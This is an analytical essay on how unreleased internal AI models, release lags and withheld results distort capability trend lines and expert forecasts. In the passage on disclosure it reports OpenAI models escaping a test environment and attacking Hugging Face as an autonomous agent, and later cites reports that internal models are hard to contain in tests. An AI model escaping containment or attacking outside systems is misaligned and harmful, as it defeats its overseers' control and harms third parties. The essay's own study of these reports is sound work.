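The earlier trend line rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, and at that rate 5 points takes 4.4 months. If progress has since doubled in speed, as METR judged, it takes 2.2 months. The release lag of a single model can be quite different. METR observed Mythos 5.2, the internal counterpart of Claude Fable 5.2, 47 days before Fable's release, so the lag was at least that long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

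The gap varies widely around Brinton's average. It jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the company releases one, so an average of 5 could come from a gap that was 8 points half the time and 2 points the other half. A forecaster should therefore assume a larger gap just before a release than just after one. The period starts on the day an early version of Mythos Preview reached most employees, when the gap had just jumped, so including earlier months would probably lower the average. But the chart leaves out the time when only a small team could use a model, so the true gap is larger than the chart shows. No comparable estimate exists for OpenAI or Google.

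The gap between internal and released models also affects comparisons between companies. Mozilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the best closed models available to the public by about four months on average. If Anthropic's internal models are another two to four months ahead, the best open model is about six to eight months behind the best internal one. The difference would be smaller if developers of open models also had better models they hadn't released.

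When progress speeds up, the capability gap between internal and public models grows even if the release lag stays constant. If capability rises by r points a year and the lag is L years, the gap is r × L points. For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the internal model's horizon is 2^(L/D) times as long as the public model's, where D is the doubling time in years. The table shows the gap for a three-month lag, starting from 13.6 AECI points a year and a time horizon that doubles every six months.

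| Speed of progress | Gap in AECI points | Internal time horizon compared with public |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 3.4 | 1.4 times as long |
| Twice as fast | 6.8 | 2 times as long |
| Four times as fast | 13.6 | 4 times as long |

A company could therefore release every model exactly as promptly as before, and the public would still fall further behind.

### Why companies withhold and disclose

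Keeping a model internal gives a company a head start, because its researchers can use the model before other researchers can. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty (2026) quotes this in *Living One Model Ahead* and adds that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work.

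Companies sometimes keep models and results to themselves for safety reasons. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned 72% of the bugs it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, compared with 1% for the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at the time. It also gave details of only about 1% of the security flaws the model had found, because the rest had not yet been fixed.

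Governments can also restrict access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Both interventions changed which model was the best available to the public without changing what the models could do.

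Companies also have reasons to disclose information. Business customers, for example, may demand details about training resources before they buy. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on training resources as the other nine. But three of the four, IBM, Writer and AI21, were not competing to build the most capable models, so they may have had less to hide.

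Recruits and investors want to know different things. Researchers build their careers on publications, and one former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a career killer. Investors need to believe that a company is ahead, but they don't need to know how it got there. Anthropic's statement about compute multipliers suited investors well because the company advertised its techniques without describing any. Willison quoted the statement eight days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

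Regulators have had less effect so far. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others. Most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, which are of almost no use in forecasting capability.

These motives make some kinds of results much more likely to become public than others. Companies publish mathematical proofs because they advertise a model and reveal very little about how to build one, whereas publishing a training method would give competitors the information they want. Unflattering comparisons can stay unpublished even if they have no commercial value. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look bad. A forecaster who reads only what companies announce will therefore learn more about what AI can do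 than about how it was developed, and more about its strengths than its weaknesses.

Companies also differ in which results they choose to announce, and a company can change its policy. In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The newsletter *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* remarked that Anthropic had so far chosen not to show off its unreleased models in this way. By November, Anthropic had presented its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone counting announcements would have seen Anthropic far behind in the spring and pulling ahead in the autumn, but part of that shift came from a change in what the company chose to announce.

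Companies can't always keep what their models do secret. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent, which turned out to involve OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. The public learned something about what unreleased models could do because the victim was an outside company. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI could have decided whether to tell anyone.

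### Will the gap widen?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on December 2, 2026, he argues that releasing a model will hurt the leading company more and help it less as AI does more of the work of AI research.

Patel starts from the arithmetic in the table, where the same number of months represents a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up. This is correct as long as the release lag doesn't shrink. If a company doubles its speed of progress and halves its lag, the capability gap stays the same.

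The next premise is that the lag will grow, because releasing a model takes staff and computing power away from building its successor. The company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own research doesn't need, such as making slides. One objection is that a model that speeds up research should also speed up writing interfaces and testing safeguards, although it would help less with contracts or a regulator's review.

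Patel also thinks releases may become unpopular. If each new model can do another group of workers' jobs, a company might fear a political reaction and prefer to continue its research in private. That could happen, but secrecy is also politically risky, because a government that discovered a far more capable model inside a company might respond more harshly than if it had watched the model's abilities develop in public.

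Patel's last premise is that a company will earn more in the long run by being first to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than by selling access to its current models. The evidence comes from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, which *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems now account for about a third of all Claude use, up from under a tenth in the first half of 2026. The firm also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude together take up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

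These figures support a weaker conclusion than Patel draws. The rise in internal use suggests that Claude has become more valuable to Anthropic as a research tool. But two-thirds of its use still comes from outside, and customers' payments help fund the research. A company that stopped releasing its best models would lose customers to any rival that kept releasing its own. The 70% figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for earlier years, because AI companies have always needed a great deal of computing power for research.

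Patel's argument is strongest for a company so far ahead that its second-best model still beats everyone else's best. It could sell the weaker model and keep the stronger one to itself without losing many customers. When several companies are close together, competition for customers should limit how long any of them waits to release its best model. Brinton's figures can't settle the question because they give an average over seven months, not a trend.

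Safety concerns could widen the gap between internal and released models even if competition stays close. Mills reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, say these models are far more powerful than anything the two companies have released and are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

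OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and they know things outsiders can't observe. But alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the sources may not be typical of the staff. The report also gives no scores, so "far more powerful" is hard to compare with Brinton's 5 points. Both could be right, since Brinton's data stop in late September and the companies may have built much better models since then.

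If a company stopped releasing new models altogether, the gap would grow by a full year's progress every year, or about 27 AECI points if progress ran at twice the earlier speed. Patel wants a rule that would prevent this by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Patel reasons, and Brinton agrees, that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for developing the next generation of AI. AdamYedidia mostly agrees, but doubts that an uneventful public release would show that a model is safe for that purpose.

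Mills also describes a compromise that some people favour, in which companies keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Forecasters would then see much of what the models produced but could no longer choose the tasks to test them on.

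## How missing results change a trend line

A forecaster who extends a trend line cares more about its slope than its height. If every point on a chart is five index points too low, the line still gives the right speed of progress. The speed comes out wrong only when the amount hidden changes over time. If V is the best visible score, C the true best score and H the amount hidden, then

V = C − H

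and V rises at the speed of C minus the speed at which H grows. Hidden successes and late releases both add to H. Hidden failures don't, but they cause a different problem.

### Hidden failures and hidden successes

Most capability charts plot a frontier, the highest score any model has reached by a given date. Lower scores don't affect it. If a company trains ten models and the best one sets the frontier at 160, a line through the frontier has the same height and slope whether or not the company reveals the other nine.

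Hidden failures do affect how safely anyone can extend that line. Suppose a company's best score rose by 15 points last year because three research projects added 5 points each. If outsiders know of only one failed project, they will estimate a success rate of three in four. If there were actually 57 failures, the rate was three in 60. Either way, the company should expect three successes and another 15 points next year if it makes the same number of attempts. But with four projects at 75%, the rise has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the chance of no progress is 0.4%. With 60 projects at 5%, the standard deviation is about 8 points and the chance of no progress is nearly 5%. Outsiders would therefore draw the right line, but with an error band about half as wide as it should be.

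AI trends are too short to show the true spread, which would become clear over many years because some years would be much better than others. Anthropic's trend line up to Opus 4.6, for example, is based on just eight models.

Hidden failures can also conceal that a company is running out of easy ideas. If it needed 60 projects to get three successes last year and 120 to get three this year, its score still rose by 15 points both years. The line stays straight only while the company can keep doubling its attempts, and outsiders who see only the successes can't tell that it depends on this.

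Hiding a successful model lowers the visible frontier only if that model was the best, and the size of the drop depends on the next-best model. If one company hides a model that scores 174 while another sells one that scores 172, the visible frontier is 2 points too low. When the same company has both the best internal model and the best public one, the error is the gap between those two models. Anthropic's gap averaged about 5 points on the company's own index in 2026.

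### How release lag bends the line

The public sees a model some time after the company's staff first use it. If the lag is L, the score released at time t is the one the company had reached at time t − L. When true capability rises steadily, this gives

visible slope = true slope × (1 − growth of the lag per year)

with the lag measured in years. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year while the lag grows from two months to six. At the start of the year the public gets what the company had two months earlier, and at the end it gets what the company had six months earlier. In twelve months the public has therefore seen only eight months of progress, or 10 points. The lag grew by a third of a year, and 15 × (1 − 1/3) = 10.

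For time horizons, the doubling time gets longer by the same proportion. A horizon that really doubles every six months would seem to double every nine months.

| True speed (points a year) | Lag over the year | Visible speed (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Stays at three months | 15 |
| 15 | Grows from two months to six | 10 |
| 15 | Shrinks from six months to two | 20 |
| 30 | Grows from two months to eight | 15 |

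A company that clears a backlog of unreleased models will seem to speed up even if its research hasn't. The last row is more worrying for a forecaster, because the company has doubled its speed while its releases have slowed just enough to keep the public trend unchanged. A forecaster with only public scores could not distinguish this from steady progress with a steady lag.

A constant lag leaves the slope of a straight line unchanged, but it delays evidence of any acceleration. Suppose a company's rate of improvement doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on January 1, and its lag is always three months. Public scores stay on the old line until April 1. After that, the gap between the scores and the old line grows by 15 points a year. If scores are uncertain by about 3 points, the gap is hard to see before the middle of June, more than five months after the company sped up.

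A chart can avoid the lag by dating each model from its first general use inside the company, if the company shares those dates. It has to use internal dates for every model. If it uses release dates for older models and internal dates for newer ones, a steady trend will seem to jump at the changeover. With a three-month lag and a trend of 15 points a year, the false jump is almost 4 points.

### Record-only charts and changing benchmarks

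Some charts show only the models that set a record. On these charts, a gap between points could mean either that progress stagnated or that companies kept their results secret. The charts also favour lucky scores, because a lucky model can set a record while an equally good but unlucky one is left out. If scores have a random error of 2 points, the best of five equally good models will score about 2.3 points too high, and the best of twenty about 3.7. A field that goes from testing five models a year to twenty therefore gains about 1.4 points from luck alone. That error is small next to 15 points of real progress but serious if progress has almost stopped.

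More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for these problems by preparing the same data four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a best score, one by holding each record flat until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

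Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. On three of its four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

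The difference matters because people choose which benchmarks go into an index. The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers have focused much of their training. If people drop benchmarks on which models improve slowly, the index will rise too fast.

Changing the mix of tasks in an index partway through can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose scores on programming tasks rise by 20 points a year and scores on open-ended tasks rise by 8. An index that weights them equally rises by 14 points a year. If its makers drop the open-ended tasks after a year, the index starts to rise by 20 points a year, about 1.4 times as fast, although models are still improving at the same speed on both kinds of task.

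A benchmark that every model passes is useless, so it makes sense to replace it. But people usually choose the replacements because current models fail them, and developers then train their models to do better. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this cycle might make index trends look straighter than they are.

Outsiders can check what goes into the public index. Epoch AI lists its 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that many of these models have taken a large share of the tests Epoch runs itself, and the common scale depends on this overlap. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few scores connect them to the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities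 Index (ECI)*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a change in the benchmarks has affected the AECI's slope.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR studied a trend from inside Anthropic, with what it called unprecedented access, and published its assessment on November 5. A team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

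Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores in Anthropic's records.

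METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Cotra's summary gives the earlier period as twelve months, but it was about nineteen. Scores rose by about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 a year in the earlier one. If the earlier rate was 15, the confidence interval puts the later rate between roughly 22 and 42 points a year.

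That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to build the index. When METR varied the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the same interval and range. According to Brinsa, the range comes from different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

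Such assumptions matter most near the top of the scale. On an ordinary S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark requires almost twice as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. If the last few tasks are unusually hard, the same 5 percentage points represent even more progress. The newest models score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so their place on the scale depends heavily on an assumption that can barely be tested against the data.

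When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the speed-up. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may understate it.

The history of the public index supports the idea that Anthropic had an unusually slow start. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, attributes that year's acceleration of the overall frontier to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025. If that attribution is right, adding OpenAI's models makes the line before October 2025 steeper, so the change afterwards looks smaller. A forecaster interested in the whole field should therefore start from 1.4 rather than 1.9.

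Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and the team did not all agree. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

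### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping rival developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

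The hidden evidence might not settle the matter even if it were published. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR had seen all the evidence when it estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, and the published AECI data alone give 1.9. So the redacted evidence apparently did not move METR's central estimate far from what the public can calculate. It may have mattered more for METR's conclusions about the cause of the speed-up, for which the published report contains much less evidence.

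Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how redaction can remove uncertainty as well as facts. In the public version, the company said the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was close to the private estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to 2.

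This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Can other evidence confirm the speed-up?

Outsiders can ask whether the claimed speed-up is consistent with how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. Cotra assumes that the rate at which researchers find better methods depends equally on their labour and on the computing power they have for experiments:

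rate of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress through methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. With no extra computing power for experiments, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the factor at about 10 today, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

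In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Under Cotra's formula, that seems to match the speed-up. But in April, when staff reported a factor of about 4, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help them roughly ten times as much to double overall progress. By that estimate, a factor of 12 is much too small to double overall progress. The polls are too weak to confirm or refute the speed-up, since staff voted with emoji reactions after little thought, and METR gave the results limited weight.

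OpenAI's data may be evidence against the claim that AI almost doubled Anthropic's speed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if it had, OpenAI should show a large effect too, because its models are not far behind. Researchers at OpenAI were using far more AI in November than in July and changing about eight times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments each one ran had almost levelled off.

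This is fair but not conclusive evidence against a large speed-up at OpenAI. Limited computing power could hold down the number of experiments while AI helps researchers choose better ones. Anthropic may also work differently. One of its researchers told METR that AI had led staff to try far more ideas, including experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up.

### What the unreleased models add

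Anthropic's public models already suggest an acceleration. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with an earlier one of about 1.7, from the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and attributes the increase to recent internal models (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The difference is well within METR's confidence interval, so adding those models hardly changed the estimated speed.

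The newer internal models did change which explanations fit. Mowshowitz writes that with the public models alone, someone could argue that capability had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. The internal models continue to climb after the jump, which doesn't fit that explanation. Brinsa says, more cautiously, that they make a lasting change of trend look more plausible.

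The acceleration is visible even without internal models. An estimate of 1.7 is an acceleration, and nostalgebraist finds the change in Anthropic's scores on the ordinary public index. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, therefore goes too far in saying that it shows up only when internal models are included. Internal models are useful mainly because they fill in the months between releases. A few extra scores from the right months can help more in telling a jump from a steeper slope than many more scores for old models.

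Small delays account for little of the gap. Two internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and score about 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model, and calculates that the difference equals about three weeks of progress at the new speed. The larger gaps come from internal models with no public equivalent.

### A jump or a change of slope

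In spring 2026 the case for a jump was strong, because Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's old trend line while Opus 4.7 was almost on it. If Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after Mythos Preview, which may have left too little time for Anthropic to use Mythos in developing Opus.

Mythos may simply have been a bigger model. One commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that a company gets a one-time gain in its index when it starts training a larger class of model. After that, scores should rise at the old rate from a higher starting point.

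Fitting a straight line through a jump can make the slope look steeper. Suppose Anthropic's scores kept rising by 15 points a year, but also jumped by 5.8 points (Mythos Preview's height above the old line) in late February 2026, when staff got an early version of the model. A line that starts from the old trend in October 2025 and runs through a year of evenly spaced scores would rise by about 22 points a year. That would look like a 1.5-times speed-up, even though the underlying rate hadn't changed. The jump would have to be about 11 points, almost twice as large, to produce the 1.9-times speed-up that METR found. A 5.8-point jump could therefore explain about half of the extra slope, but probably not all of it.

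dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart to test a combination of the two. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. When the steeper slope began ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, it was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay concludes that Anthropic is now moving about twice as fast as before, but that the figure for much of 2026 was more like 1.5.

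Both 1.63 and 1.69 are inside METR's confidence interval, which weakens this refit's challenge to METR. The refit also has an advantage in any comparison of fit, because a curve that can both jump and change slope will always match past data at least as well as one that can only change slope, even if no jump occurred. Epoch's test of predicting later scores would be fairer, but too few models have come out since the Mythos jump for it to be informative yet.

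When dprkay left out the larger Mythos models, the recent trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long. Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points behind Mythos Preview relative to the old line, so at those rates the smaller models would catch up in seven to ten months. dprkay suspects that they are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, some of the recent rise is another one-time gain.

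Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its own benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* mentions that Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but the conversion seems to contain errors. EconoTimes reports that METR gave this kind of overfitting as one reason its estimate might be too high.

nostalgebraist accepts that the slope changed but doubts that AI research assistants were the reason. OpenAI's speed roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speed may have doubled for the same reason a year later. After OpenAI's change its scores rose in a roughly straight line, so this account implies that Anthropic will keep its new speed without accelerating further. If AI is causing the speed-up, as METR thinks, better models could make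 progress faster still. But the 2024 episode is also a reminder that a jump and a steeper slope can arrive together, as Epoch found for reasoning models.

The forecast depends heavily on which reading is used. The table extends each one for a year from October 2026, assuming an old speed of 15 points a year and no further acceleration.

| Reading | Speed after the change (points a year) | Points gained by October 2027 |
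|---|---|---|
| A jump only | 15 | 15 |
| A jump and a moderately steeper slope | 24 | 24 |
| A change of slope only | 29 | 29 |

### Which data would decide

The most direct test is to follow models of the same size, dating each from its first general use inside the company. After six months, the scores predicted by a jump alone and by a full change of slope would differ by 7 points, which should be enough to tell them apart. dprkay's combination would be only about 2 points below METR's trend after six months and 5 points below it after a year, so noise could hide that difference for longer than most forecasters can wait.

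Knowing how much compute went into training each model would answer the question sooner. METR has ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but dprkay notes that this might rule out only a steeper trend, not a one-time increase with Mythos. If Mythos Preview used far more compute than the trend predicts and later models returned to the trend, most of the jump came from size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. Nobody outside Anthropic has reliable figures for the company's own trend.

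Scores on new benchmarks that Anthropic had no chance to train for would show how much of the rise was overfitting. The scores would have to cover both old and new models, because the slope can't be calculated from new models alone.

It would also help if Anthropic disclosed the size class of each internal model that METR's chart identifies only by number. Without that information, dprkay had to guess from Model 4's high score that it was a Mythos model. If the size classes were public, outsiders could fit separate lines without guessing, and competitors would learn much less than they would from the compute figures.

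## How missing results shape what experts believe

Most experts on AI work outside the leading companies and rely on the same public papers, models and charts as everyone else. If a company has a much better model that it hasn't released, nearly all of them will underestimate how capable the best AI is. The company's own staff know more, but they have to keep most of it confidential, and they have an interest in how the company looks. People also choose whether to publish their predictions, so published predictions are a selected sample.

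### Which predictions get published

The research project AI Impacts argues in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that public predictions of human-level AI probably lean early, and gives five reasons. One is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, so someone with an ordinary view has little reason to write a book about it. This favours both very early and very late predictions. Another is that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years will worry about it more, and so talk about it more, than someone who expects it in a hundred, which favours only early predictions.

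Collections of AI predictions can leave out people who doubt that AI will arrive by a given date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A dataset of AI predictions counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but ignored Kapor, who had taken the other side. Careful record-keeping can fix that, but some people who expect AI late never mention their dates. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 include it in their books, and the other five leave it out. The median of the five published dates is about 2025, while the median of all ten is 2050.

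The fifth reason is that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it. Surveys of experts also have this problem, but AI Impacts expects the other four to affect them much less. Survey respondents answer the questions by default, so they don't need to have something surprising to say. They usually agree to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and their answers are usually anonymous.

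AI Impacts estimated, very roughly, that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. That range is too wide to help much when many forecasts now fall within the next few years. The estimate also compares public predictions only with what experts in general believe, and those experts can be wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. A mathematician at Anthropic proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026, so moving an early public prediction towards the survey's date would have made it less accurate.

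### How much agreement is worth

If 40 experts make independent errors, their average will be much more accurate than a typical one of them. But experts who rely on the same record share some of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. If n experts have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

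If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of n independent experts' estimates has variance σ²/n. A correlation of r between each pair of errors raises that to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same variance as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With r = 0.5, 40 experts are therefore equivalent to 40/20.5, or about two, independent experts.

| Number of experts | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
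|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so beyond a certain point it is pointless to ask more people who read the same things.

A correlation of 0.5 between experts' errors means that the record they share causes as much error as everything else combined. Suppose secrecy about internal models adds the same error to every outside estimate of the frontier, with a standard deviation of 3 index points, and each expert's own judgement adds an independent error of the same size. A single expert's total error then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging 40 experts reduces it only to 3.04, because averaging nearly eliminates the individual errors but leaves the shared one unchanged.

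Experts can disagree widely without being independent, because an error they all share shifts every answer together and leaves the spread unchanged. Nobody can detect that shared error until the true answer is known, and estimating how strongly experts' errors are correlated takes many questions with known answers.

### Forecasting records

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for good forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, checking where each true value fell within the range of outcomes that Metaculus had forecast. Unbiased forecasts should be too high about as often as too low, and the analysis found no evidence of bias overall. But forecasters had underestimated progress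 on benchmarks, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. They were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, though the number ranged from 25 to 100. Correlated errors could explain this. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.2, 25 forecasters are equivalent to 4.3 independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to 4.8.

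The website AI Digest ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, when some people thought AI progress was stalling. It asked for forecasts for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents, who came mostly through social media and a newsletter, were not typical of AI researchers. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of their median forecasts with the outcomes.

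| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

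The respondents did well on benchmarks. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue.

The FrontierMath forecast looks nearly perfect because it combines two very different groups of forecasts, made before and after OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey. The model scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch, the median before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3 had already beaten the earlier median. The announcement therefore raised the median forecast from roughly 10% to roughly 50%.

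Different people answered before and after the announcement, and the organisers updated the starting scores, but neither change seems enough to explain such a large jump without the news about o3. The later group may have overshot partly because OpenAI had run its own tests of o3. Epoch's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 only about 19%.

Some respondents lowered their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. High scores came out anyway, so allowing for secrecy made these forecasts worse. The respondents also started from too low a number, because the organisers told everyone that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1.

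Missing results can affect the outcomes used to score forecasts, as well as the forecasts themselves. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. A forecaster can therefore score well by predicting what will be published and still be wrong about the best capability reached.

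The largest of these records comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has surveyed a panel every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

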